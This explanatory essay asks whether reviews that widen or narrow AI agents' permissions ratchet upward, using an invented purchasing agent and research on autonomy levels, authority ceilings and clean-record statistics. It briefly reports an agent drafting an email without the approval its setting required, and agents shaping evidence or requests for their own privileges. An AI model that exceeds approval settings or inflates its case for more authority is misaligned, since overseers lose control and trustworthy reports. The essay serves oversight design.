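# Ratchet effects in the review of operational boundaries for autonomous AI

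## Operational boundaries and the reviews that change them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that can answer questions and also take actions such as running programs, editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Any organisation that uses one has to decide which actions need a person's approval. The *operational boundary* defines the actions the agent may take, the resources it may use, and the places and conditions in which it may operate without case-by-case human approval. Engineers also call it an envelope.

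Operational boundaries differ widely between organisations. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews showing that some safety-critical organisations only let AI complete code inside components that people have designed. At another organisation, agents help to write requirements, code and tests, and to analyse legal documents, while people oversee the work more than they control it.

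Boundaries can also change through a *boundary review*, a scheduled or triggered decision to widen, keep or narrow them. A wider boundary lets the agent do more without approval. In principle, reviews can expand or reduce an agent's authority in response to evidence about the agent. It is an open question whether they do both in practice or act like a ratchet, in which widening is easier than narrowing.

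In an invented example, a company runs a purchasing agent that watches stock levels, compares quotes and orders supplies. It may spend up to $500 per order; larger orders wait for a manager's approval. Every month the head of purchasing, a finance officer and the engineer who maintains the agent meet to review the limit. They have a one-page summary that lists the number of orders, the total spent, any complaints, and the orders that had to wait for a manager.

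### What a boundary contains

The $500 limit is the most visible part of this agent's boundary, but there are others. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, breaks an agent's authority into eleven components. The main ones look like this for the purchasing agent:

| Component | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Request quotes and place orders, but sign no contracts |
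| Resources | The purchasing account and 40 approved suppliers |
| Value limit | $500 per order |
| Human approval | A manager, for any order above $500 |
| Delegation | No handing of tasks to other agents |
| Environment | The live ordering system only |
| Duration | No expiry date: the limit stands until the panel changes it |

Shajari treats any consequential action that the boundary doesn't mention as forbidden. For example, the purchasing agent's boundary doesn't mention selling surplus stock, so the agent may not sell it.

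Official guidance is similar. Singapore's government advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints at which a person must give approval, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from its digital ministry, MDDI. *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, adds operational environments to the things to limit and describes such limits as the primary defence against harmful actions.

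An agent's written boundary can differ from the one in force, so its settings page may not show which actions a person actually approves. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval" it created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automatic reviewer had inferred consent from the user's prompt. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. These products change quickly, and the researchers could observe only their outward behaviour.

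Timing can create the same gap. Shajari takes a case from OWASP, a software-security foundation, in which a procurement agent obtains authorisation for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes ahead on the old authorisation. If the panel cut the purchasing agent's limit to $200 on Monday, a $450 order already in the queue might still go out on Tuesday.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

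*Capability* is what a system can do. Permission, or *delegated authority*, is what its operators allow it to do. *Autonomy* is how far it works without involving a person. The purchasing agent can submit a $50,000 order, but it has permission to act alone only on orders up to $500.

Instructions alone do not enforce an operational boundary. In Shajari's example, a model told to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct a valid order to a broker. The instruction steers the model's behaviour, but the company has to enforce the boundary where the order would leave it, at a point the model does not control.

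Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, further divide capability into competence (what the agent can infer or plan) and affordance (which actions the surrounding software makes possible), and distinguish both from authority. A better model would raise the purchasing agent's competence, and a connection to a new supplier's website would add an affordance. Neither is a decision to extend the agent's authority, though either can change what happens under the old limit.

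Autonomy is a separate choice again. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set it deliberately, holding capability and environment fixed. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can affect very little, yet it may run all day without supervision. A far more powerful agent may stop to consult its user at every step. They define five levels by the role left to the user:

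1. **Operator.** The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** User and agent share the planning and the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and executes, and turns to the user for preferences and expertise.
4. **Approver.** The user steps in only when the agent hits an obstacle, lacks a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
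5. **Observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of control.

The purchasing agent operates at two of these levels at once. The manager is an approver for orders above $500, and the company is close to being an observer for orders below that amount. Raising the limit to $750 would move every order between $500 and $750 from the fourth level to roughly the fifth without changing the agent's capability. Assigning a single level to a whole agent can therefore mislead. One respondent in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, for example, described an organisation where AI had wide authority over coding and code review but people made the architecture decisions.

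Organisations sometimes allow an AI system less autonomy than it can handle. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme at ExxonMobil that rates capability and permission on separate five-point scales. The capability rating sets the highest level of autonomy that reviewers may consider, and they then decide how much of it to grant based on risk, reversibility and accountability. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do the whole job unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential steps because an unchecked repair can corrupt downstream data. Another system helps engineers who face about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well. Both systems operate one level below their capability rating. The scheme's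 designers chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases show that such restraint is workable, but not how common it is or how long it lasts once a system has performed well.

### When one boundary contains another

To say that a review widened a boundary, one needs a way of comparing the boundary before with the boundary after. Shajari supplies one. Let $q$ stand for a particular request, such as "order $300 of printer paper from supplier 12", and write $q \models A$ when boundary $A$ allows it. Boundary $A$ is contained in boundary $B$, written $A \preceq B$, when $A$ is no more permissive than $B$ in any dimension. It follows that every request allowed under $A$ is also allowed under $B$:

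$$\{q : q \models A\} \subseteq \{q : q \models B\}$$

If the two differ, a move from $A$ to $B$ is a widening and a move from $B$ to $A$ is a narrowing.

If the panel raises the purchasing agent's limit from $500 to $750 and changes nothing else, the change is a widening, because the agent can still place every order it could before and can now place a $600 order as well. Cutting the supplier list from 40 to 25 alone is a narrowing. If the panel does both at the same meeting, a $600 order from a retained supplier passes only under the new boundary, and a $200 order from a dropped supplier passes only under the old one. Neither boundary contains the other, so containment, which is a partial order, does not rank them. Shajari calls a move between two such boundaries a lateral reconfiguration.

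Lateral changes deserve some suspicion because they are easy to present as neutral. Raising an agent's limit while trimming its suppliers, for example, may be a poor exchange if the agent hardly ever used the suppliers it lost. In Zhang and Zhang's scheme, a narrowing needs no evidence, but a lateral change has to pass the same evidence test as a widening. That seems right, since a lateral change also lets the agent do something it could not do before.

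Dimensions also interact. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends data over a network may each look harmless, but Zhang and Zhang point out that the pair lets an agent leak the files. Similarly, a higher limit approved in March and a longer supplier list approved in April together let the purchasing agent place large orders with unfamiliar suppliers, which neither change would permit alone. Panel members who look only at the line that changed will miss this combined effect. They may also overlook that the limit applies per order, so the agent can already buy $900 of goods in two orders of $450.

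### The ceiling and the authority beneath it

A single number like $500 can hide two different decisions. Shajari separates them. The *ceiling* is the widest authority that the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, has declared acceptable. The authority *currently justified* is the part of it that present evidence, present conditions and the applicable policy support. It may grow or shrink, but it always stays within the ceiling:

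$$A_{\text{current}} \preceq A_{\text{ceiling}}$$

Say the company's finance director has set a ceiling of $2,000 per order, and the monthly panel currently allows $500. The panel can raise or lower its limit within that ceiling as evidence comes in, but it needs a new decision from the director to go higher.

In Shajari's scheme, evidence can support an agent's authority only if it is valid, which includes being authentic and up to date, and applies to the current situation. A successful trial of the purchasing agent is still a genuine result after the company switches to a new model, but it may be weak evidence about the system now placing the orders. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent stays the same but its environment changes. In Shajari's main example, a market disruption puts a trading agent outside the conditions in which its owners evaluated it. Its authority might then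 contract from live trading to smaller positions, mandatory approval or recommendations only, and recover when suitable evidence is available again.

Zhang and Zhang insist that a record of good performance, however long, should not raise the limit on an agent's privileges. The agent's own activity often generates the test results, error rates and task histories that would justify the increase, which gives the agent partial control over its own privileges. Such evidence can be used to set how much of the permitted range is in use, but only a new grant from the user can extend the range.

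Both papers mainly propose designs. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often authority drifts in deployed systems, and Shajari tested a prototype only in simulated trading. Neither scheme specifies where an organisation should set the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang concede that a high ceiling weakens the protection and a low one interrupts useful work. With a $50,000 ceiling above its $500 limit, the purchasing agent would be formally bounded, but the monthly panel would be the only meaningful control.

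### What prompts a review, and who conducts it

Some reviews are scheduled, like the purchasing panel's monthly meeting. Their advantage is that they happen even if nobody has noticed a problem. Others respond to an event, most commonly a change to the system, an incident or a request.

A new model is the obvious change, but Zhang and Zhang list six kinds that can make an old permission stale:

- the model, its instructions or its stored memory;
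- its tools and credentials;
- the other agents to which it delegates work;
- the phase of the task;
- the outside content that has come to influence its behaviour;
- the approval, logging or rollback mechanisms that made the original permission safe.

Phase is the easiest to overlook. When a coding agent moves from testing a program on a local machine to releasing it, the consequences of its next action change even though every component stays the same. The purchasing agent makes a similar change when it moves from comparing quotes to committing money.

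*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives a useful list of incident triggers, including a security alert about a harmful action, declining performance, spending beyond the budget, and work that fails a check. These triggers are intended more for automatically reassigning tasks in progress than for convening a committee.

Requests to change a boundary usually come from people who find it inconvenient, such as staff who are tired of waiting for a manager to approve a $520 order. The agent can also make a request when its plan requires a new service or a larger budget. Zhang and Zhang would treat that request as only a proposal, since an attacker who has corrupted an agent's memory has also corrupted its account of what it needs. The reason for a review tends to set its agenda. Reviewers consider reducing the agent's authority after an incident, whereas users nearly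 always ask for it to be expanded. A boundary that changes mainly on request will therefore tend to widen even if every reviewer is fair.

Zheng and colleagues write that projects at ExxonMobil enter through an established intake process. A questionnaire covers each project's risks, trained AI risk advisers take part, and a dashboard tracks the project afterwards. They add that mixed groups of engineers, researchers, lawyers and risk staff often assess autonomy in large organisations, which is one reason Zheng and colleagues keep the number of levels small. The reviewers ask whether the risk is acceptable at a given level of autonomy. The lowest level is the last they consider, and a system that is too risky even there goes back for redesign.

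Feng and colleagues instead propose that an outside reviewer (a government institute, a non-profit or a company) issue certificates of autonomy. The developer would give the reviewer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The reviewer would also run its own private tests. A change of tools or environment could invalidate the certificate. Renewal could be faster if the updates are minor and the reviewer has approved an earlier version. This saves effort, but it also makes reviewers more likely to compare the agent with the last approved version rather than the first.

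Much everyday reviewing happens without a committee. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) set constraints in advance, watched the agent work or checked the result afterwards. How closely they supervised it varied with risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure, though time pressure is unrelated to the agent's reliability. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that having one AI agent act and another review the action provides weaker security than dividing these roles between two people. Organisations short of reviewers may be tempted to use a second agent anyway.

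Reviewers depend on what someone has recorded. The purchasing panel's monthly summary shows every order that waited for a manager, so the panel sees the delays the limit causes. The summary also includes any complaints. But it lists an overpriced order that nobody questioned as an ordinary completed purchase.

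## What makes a series of widenings a ratchet

Suppose the purchasing panel raises the agent's limit by 25% at every monthly review. The limit goes from $500 to $625, then to $781, and after twelve reviews it has reached about $7,276:

$$500 \times 1.25^{12} \approx 7{,}276$$

The largest order the agent can place without asking anyone is now more than fourteen times what it was a year earlier. The seventh raise takes the limit past the finance director's $2,000 ceiling, so the director must have agreed to lift that too.

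Two companies could follow exactly this path for different reasons, so we can't tell from the number whether anything went wrong. At the first company, a manager has been approving orders between $500 and $625 by hand. Before raising the limit from $500 to $625, the panel counts how many of those orders the manager had to correct, and a buyer compares a sample of the prices with the market. The company has decided in advance how many bad orders it can accept, and how large they can be, and the panel raises the limit only if the sample supports it. At the second company, the panel reads the one-page summary, sees several delayed orders and no complaints, and raises the limit by 25%.

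Every raise at the careful company is a *justified widening*, meaning that the evidence available at the review supports it at the level of risk the company has accepted. The raises at the careless company are *unjustified widenings*, and small errors in them can compound over a year. Whether a widening is justified depends on the review, not on how the agent later performs. The careless company's agent may never waste any money, and the careful company's agent may still place a terrible order next week.

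Neither history is yet a ratchet. That depends on how hard it would be to go back.

### Three tests

The clearest sign of a ratchet is that narrowing the boundary takes more evidence or effort than widening it. For example, the panel might raise a limit informally but require a written case, a documented loss and the consent of several departments to lower it. Comparing the requirements for raises and cuts of similar size would reveal this asymmetry. The asymmetry can also run the other way, as in Zhang and Zhang's scheme, which requires evidence only for widening.

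Ratchets also produce *history dependence*: two systems in the same present condition hold different authority because of their histories. "Present condition" has to include the evidence that is valid today. Otherwise an agent with a year of audited orders would count as the same as an agent with none, and any authority it had earned would look suspicious. Let $A_t$ be the boundary after review $t$ and $E_t$ the valid evidence at that review. A boundary without history dependence follows from the evidence alone, while a boundary with it also follows from the previous boundary:

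$$A_t = f(E_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad A_t = f(E_t,\, A_{t-1})$$

Suppose the panel raises the limit when fewer than 1% of orders are bad and lowers it only when more than 5% are. An agent with 3% bad orders then keeps whatever limit it has. That is $500 for an agent that never did better, and $7,276 for one that had a very good year before it declined. A panel starting afresh would not give the second agent $7,276. A gap between the two thresholds can be useful, as in a thermostat, where it stops the heating from switching on and off every minute. It becomes worrying when the standard for keeping authority allows more risk than the company has accepted.

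The remaining test is *persistence*, meaning that the boundary stays wide after its original reason has gone. Suppose the panel made its fifth raise, from $1,221 to $1,526, because a shortage required orders to go out within minutes. The shortage ends in the autumn. If the limit stays at $1,526 or above and nobody offers a new reason, the boundary meets this test. A new reason would justify keeping the limit, provided someone states it and checks it.

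The two companies show why these tests have to be separate from the question of whether the widenings were justified. In month thirteen, both switch their agents to a new model and the share of bad orders rises. If the careful company's panel lowers the limit as readily as it raised it, there is no ratchet, despite twelve widenings in a row. If the panel points to its good year and demands proof of serious harm before it will cut the limit, a series of justified widenings has become a ratchet. The careless company might have a new finance officer who puts the limit back to $500 in one meeting, in which case its boundary was easy to reverse even though its reviews were poor. The most worrying case is a widening that is both unjustified and hard to reverse.

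### Earned trust, slippery slopes and other relatives

Earned trust is authority that grows as the evidence for it strengthens and would shrink if that evidence weakened. While the evidence is good, earned trust looks just like a ratchet, because the limit rises under both. They differ only when bad evidence appears or good evidence is lost, because earned trust then lowers the limit and a ratchet doesn't. A company whose agent has had only good months therefore can't tell from its own record which of the two it has.

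A series of widenings is a ratchet when the widenings are hard to reverse. This differs from a slippery slope, in which one widening makes the next more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh examined how one legal decision can make a later, broader one more likely. He later serialised the article on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, where *Slippery Slope June* warns that the metaphor wrongly suggests a single mechanism.

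The mechanism that best fits a monthly review is tolerance of small changes. *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes* introduces it with the parable of the frog in slowly heated water: people resist the outright loss of a right but may not resist its slow erosion. Someone who fights hard over a minor measure can also look extremist or petty, and Volokh discusses the desire to avoid that impression in a follow-up. The finance officer might flatly refuse to go from $500 to $7,276, yet find it awkward to object to an increase of $125 in January and another of $156 in February.

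Other mechanisms would affect the panel too. People tend to assume that a rule has sound reasons behind it because it exists, according to *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*. A manager who joins the panel when the limit is $3,725 may assume that somebody once checked that figure. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* describes middle positions that fail because they are hard to administer. Volokh's example is the US Supreme Court, which came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to apply. Similarly, a purchasing limit that varied by supplier and type of goods might be the safest design, but the panel might still replace it with a higher flat limit because nobody wants to maintain the list.

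The reasons a panel accepts matter as much as the size of its steps. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that in law, ethics and public policy, actions usually require justification, so slippery slopes involve arguments as well as actions. A panel that once accepts "no complaints this month" as a reason for a limit of $625 has no principled place to stop, because the same reason would support a limit of $50,000 just as well.

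The limit could still come back down. Tolerance of small changes could even help, since cutting the limit by 20% a month would bring it back to $500 after twelve reviews, and each cut might be as easy to accept as each raise was. A series of widenings becomes a ratchet only if something blocks or discourages the cuts.

*Function creep* is a change in what a system is for that looks like more of the same. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity. If the company began using the purchasing agent's records to rate its staff, that would be function creep, even though the spending limit had not changed. Koops places the idea near both ratchet effects and slippery slopes. According to an essay published by the AI Now Institute, such changes should not be treated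 as exceptions, because the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. If that is right, a boundary that limits only the size of an agent's actions does not cover a change that its owners should expect.

Economists use "ratchet effect" in another sense. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls it an almost universal feature of economic planning that current performance helps to set future targets. A factory that does well this year gets a harder target next year, so its managers have to weigh this year's bonus against the harder target, and they may hold back. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects in an experiment, but found that competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers.

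In both cases good performance changes what happens next, but the incentives differ. Workers who expect a harder target have a reason to hide how well they can do, while a team that wants a higher spending limit for its agent has a reason to make the agent look as good as possible. Reviewers who borrow the economists' model would therefore watch for understated performance, when overstated performance is the more likely problem.

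### Higgs's claim and the missing mechanism

The best-known claim about a ratchet of authority is the economic historian Robert Higgs's argument, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of the US federal government. According to a summary by the economics website Econlib, the government raised taxes, started spending programmes and took on regulatory powers during the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. Much of the added power receded after each crisis, but the government's power never fell back to its earlier level.

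Many economists tested this idea on government spending and found little support for it. Higgs replies in *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, written for the Independent Institute, that spending is only one part of government and that the more important legacies are institutional and ideological. He gives the example of educated Americans who served in government during the Second World War and returned to their law offices and classrooms with contacts and beliefs that influenced foreign policy for decades. Similarly, the purchasing company's panel might restore the $500 limit after the managers who used to check quotes have moved to other work and staff have come to see any wait for approval as a fault. But if a ratchet can persist in beliefs after every measured quantity has fallen, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the idea.

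In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) criticize the legal version of the theory, in which each emergency leaves the executive with more power than before. They mainly object that the theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise and then prevents them from falling. They also find its assumptions about people's rationality implausible, since citizens who could foresee that a temporary power would become permanent should presumably take that into account before agreeing to it.

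Posner and Vermeule also think that long-term technological and demographic change explains the rise of executive power better than repeated emergencies do. They add that believers in the ratchet ignore possible opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights. Some scholars have proposed a "libertarian ratchet", which *Justifying Wartime Limits on Civil Rights and Liberties* (2013) describes as the idea that wars have produced ever more respect for civil liberties. Posner and Vermeule reject that version too. In their view, even a real ratchet may do no harm, because it prevents a return to an earlier status quo that sometimes should change.

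In *The NSA Surveillance Controversy*, Givens (2013) lists reasons why US anti-terrorism laws might ratchet, though he does not try to prove that they do. Ending a law takes political effort unless it expires on a set date. Agencies stand to lose staff and money if the law ends. A politician who repeals a law a week before an attack will be blamed, even if the repeal had nothing to do with the attack. Givens also allows that such laws may last because they work, which would make their survival a case of earned trust.

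These mechanisms don't necessarily carry over to AI, and the fear of blame may have the opposite effect there. It keeps security measures in place because the public punishes whoever removes a safeguard. An approval limit on an AI agent is also a safeguard, and a manager who raised it shortly before a ruinous order would be an obvious person to blame, so the same fear should make limits harder to widen. Legal design also matters, since powers that persist in one system may recede in another. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, offers Germany as a partial counterexample to France and Israel because the German constitution distinguishes four kinds of emergency and requires formal legislative approval for each.

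### What a claim about AI has to show

Showing that AI boundaries ratchet requires cases in which limits rose further than the evidence supported, or stayed up when the evidence weakened. Rising limits alone are not enough, because AI systems have improved and careful reviewers would also have raised their limits in response. Posner and Vermeule raise the same difficulty about executive power and technology.

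A ratchet also needs a mechanism that affects raises and cuts differently. The purchasing panel's monthly summary may be one, since it shows the drawbacks of a narrow limit every month but rarely shows those of a wide one. One way to test this explanation is to give the panel a monthly audit of prices and see whether it begins to make cuts.

Identifying a ratchet requires counting reversals as well as widenings, including informal reversals, such as an engineer withdrawing a credential without calling a meeting. A company that widened its AI's boundaries forty times and narrowed them thirty times would not fit the term well. The absence of any narrowing is little evidence of a ratchet unless something happened that should have led the company to narrow the boundaries.

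A rational panel that knows its raises to the limit will stick should ask for more evidence before each one, and a good account of the ratchet would explain why it doesn't. Perhaps the members change every few months, or the staff who benefit from faster orders are not the ones who answer for losses. A limit may also never return to $500 because $500 was too low to begin with, so anyone claiming a ratchet has to show that the widenings were unjustified when they were made or became so later.

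### Ratchets in US welfare algorithms

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, comes closer than most ratchet theories to meeting these demands. He asks whether welfare algorithms drift from supporting recipients towards controlling them, and whether the return is harder. He compares six state and county systems:

| System | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
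| New York fraud detection | Unemployment insurance | An emergency tool from 2020 became permanent |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Unemployment insurance | It falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud; courts and legislators intervened |
| HealthChoice Illinois | Assigning Medicaid recipients to health plans | State law entrenched it, and it reached about 80% of recipients |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child welfare | Nine years of outside pressure moved none of the features he coded |
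| Washington foster care | Help for young people leaving care | The legislature twice reinforced its supportive purpose |
| Los Angeles County | Preventing homelessness | No shift towards control in four years |

Dedyaev used process tracing, which tests a proposed cause by reconstructing the sequence of events in each case. He drew on 52 documents to score each system on six features at two or three points in its history, which gave 84 scores across fourteen time points. The features are the match between declared and actual function, the quality of appeals, how firmly law fixes the system in place, human oversight, the results the agency advertises, and who bears the burden of false positives.

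The systems drifted in their function, appeals and legal codification. In Michigan, for instance, a system that officials had presented as support came to operate as control, and appeals that were formally available became practically out of reach. Human oversight and the allocation of error costs did not change in established systems. Dedyaev found no routine changes back towards support, where "routine" means that no court or legislature forced the change.

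He suggests this happens because agencies can count some results and not others. Money saved and violations detected fit easily into a budget request, but a crisis that never happened does not. New York's labour department advertised more than $36 billion in prevented fraud, then could not document the figure when the state comptroller's auditors asked. The comparison cases strengthen this explanation. In Los Angeles, where a research laboratory was attached to the programme, the supportive results could also be measured and presented publicly. The purchasing panel's summary has much the same bias towards what can be counted.

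Los Angeles also has most of the conditions that blocked drift. The county bears the consequences of errors, so a mistake may give someone help they don't need but can't lead to a penalty. People exercise judgment before the algorithm's output becomes a decision, no law ties anyone's entitlements to the model, and outsiders evaluate the programme continuously. Washington has a further condition, a law that commits the system to its supportive goal. Blocking drift doesn't guarantee a good system, though. Allegheny's tool stayed stable for nine years and lacked an appeal procedure throughout.

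The evidence that reversal is difficult is thinner than the evidence for drift. Michigan is the only case in which Dedyaev could observe everything that reversal required. He contrasts the single administrative decision that started MiDAS in 2013 with nine years of outside intervention and a $20 million settlement in 2024. But he dates the automated fraud findings to 2013–2015, so much of that time went on establishing liability and compensating people rather than switching the system off. He also concludes that established systems need strong outside force to move in *either* direction, which describes general inertia as well as a ratchet.

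Other limits affect the whole study. Dedyaev chose the cases for their roles in the theory, so they can't show how common drift is. He did all the scoring himself, and the documents are fullest where a system caused a public fight. He also weakens his case against crises as the explanation for drift by treating MiDAS as a product of the pandemic, although Michigan introduced it in 2013.

The largest gap in applying these cases to AI boundaries is that they concern control over recipients rather than authority delegated to a machine. An algorithm can become harsher on recipients without gaining any power to act alone. Human oversight, the feature closest to delegated authority, did not drift. Both systems did grow in reach, as New York extended its tool to a neighbouring programme and Illinois went from a pilot to the whole state. Dedyaev reports no series of boundary reviews behind either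 expansion.

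## How much a clean record proves, and how repeated reviews multiply errors

The simplest argument for raising the purchasing agent's limit is that nothing has gone wrong so far. Its strength depends on how many orders the agent has placed and on whether the next orders will be like them. The calculations about the purchasing agent below use invented figures.

### The rule of three

Suppose every order has the same probability $p$ of containing a serious error, and the outcome of one order has no bearing on the next. The probability that $n$ orders in a row are all free of serious errors is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually ask which $p$ would make such a record a 5% event:

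$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ independent trials without a failure is about $3/n$. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. They credit the formula to Hanley and apply it when $n$ is above 30.

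If the purchasing agent has placed 300 orders without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate is about 1%. An agent with a true rate of 1% would still complete 300 orders without a serious error about one time in twenty. Once the agent places 3,000 orders a month, a 1% rate would mean about 30 serious errors a month.

Short records prove very little. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, because ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. (The 24 shuttle flights before the loss of Challenger could not rule out a rate of about 12%.) They work at a company that sells controls for agents, and they turn the formula round so that an operator can choose a tolerable failure rate and read off the evidence it requires:

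| Tolerable failure rate | Clean trials in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The 25.9% bound is the highest failure rate that the record can't exclude, not a forecast. Taneja and Weber point out that someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the eleventh trial at 1 in 12, or about 8%. The true rate might also be zero.

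A low failure rate per action can still mean a high risk over a month. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one. An operator who can tolerate only one failure per quarter has to work out the acceptable rate per action from that limit.

Reviewers can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose the 300 clean orders went to twelve suppliers, 25 to each. The bound for each supplier is about 11%, so a panel that averaged the twelve bounds would get 11% for the agent as a whole, although the pooled record supports a bound of 1%.

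### What breaks the inference

The rule assumes that the future resembles the past and that the record is complete. Five common changes undermine one assumption or the other.

A company that switches models may have good reasons to expect the new one to be at least as reliable, but it needs to state them, because the old model's count of clean orders doesn't provide them.

Shajari treats results from a test environment as evidence about that environment, and separates evidence that an agent analyses well from evidence that it acts well alone. Raising an agent's limit, by definition, lets it act alone on new tasks. If the agent has only acted alone on orders below $500, its record contains no unattended orders between $500 and $625, the range the panel is about to let it handle alone.

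The rule counts every error equally, whatever its size. Suppose a serious error costs the company the full value of an order. To keep the expected loss per order constant as the limit rises from $500 to $7,276, the panel would need an error rate more than fourteen times lower, and about 4,400 clean orders instead of 300 as evidence of it.

**Correlated copies.** Thirty copies of the agent that each place one order a day produce 300 orders in ten days. If a fault tends to strike all the copies on the same day, those orders amount to something closer to ten independent trials, and the bound is back at 25.9%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking example from tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. The task has two steps, each of which succeeds 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes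 the task once in 10,000 tries. If both steps succeed whenever some hidden condition holds, it completes the task once in 100 tries, although testing each step separately would give the same results in both cases.

If staff notice only one serious error in five, 300 orders without a reported error are compatible with a true rate of about 5%, or 150 serious errors in a month of 3,000 orders. Records can also mislead by leaving out the type of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail either by stopping a driverless car needlessly or by failing to stop it when it should. It shows that a log which records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A purchasing summary has the same defect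 if it lists "four problems" without separating late deliveries from payments to the wrong supplier.

Human approval is one way an agent's failures can go unnoticed. Taneja and Weber's method counts actions that a person approved, but widening the boundary removes that person. If the manager had been catching the bad orders, a run of clean ones is partly evidence about the manager. The panel needs to know the failure rate without review but has measured only the rate with it. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work out the rate without review from the approval record alone. A panel could get a better estimate by asking the agent to commit to each order before the manager sees it and counting every correction as a failure, but this works only if the manager spots the errors.

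How much a clean record proves also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that has failed all ten test attempts at each step of a four-step task. The testers want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the same record supports the claim for only ten. Operators who give an agent a longer running time or a memory can therefore weaken an old safety result without changing the model.

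### The limits of testing

A clean record proves little about a very dangerous system unless it covers an enormous number of trials. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined software that controls aircraft and reactors, where the requirement may be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

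Testing still takes impractically long if engineers fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

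The exception is a system that acts rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If it received one input a month in real use and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time would fall to 16 days. They set this case aside because such systems are seldom real-time. The case is more relevant to office agents, which can work through thousands of simulated orders overnight, if the simulation is realistic and someone can tell which orders the agents got wrong.

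Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in a paper on "ultra-high dependability". A system can be worse than required and still pass any feasible amount of testing. Anyone who wants assurance over a much longer period than they have observed must therefore rely mostly on what they believed beforehand.

A reviewer who starts out treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees 300 clean orders, should put the probability that the next 300 are all clean at $301/601$, or about 50%. The probability that the next 3,000 are all clean is $301/3301$, or about 9%.

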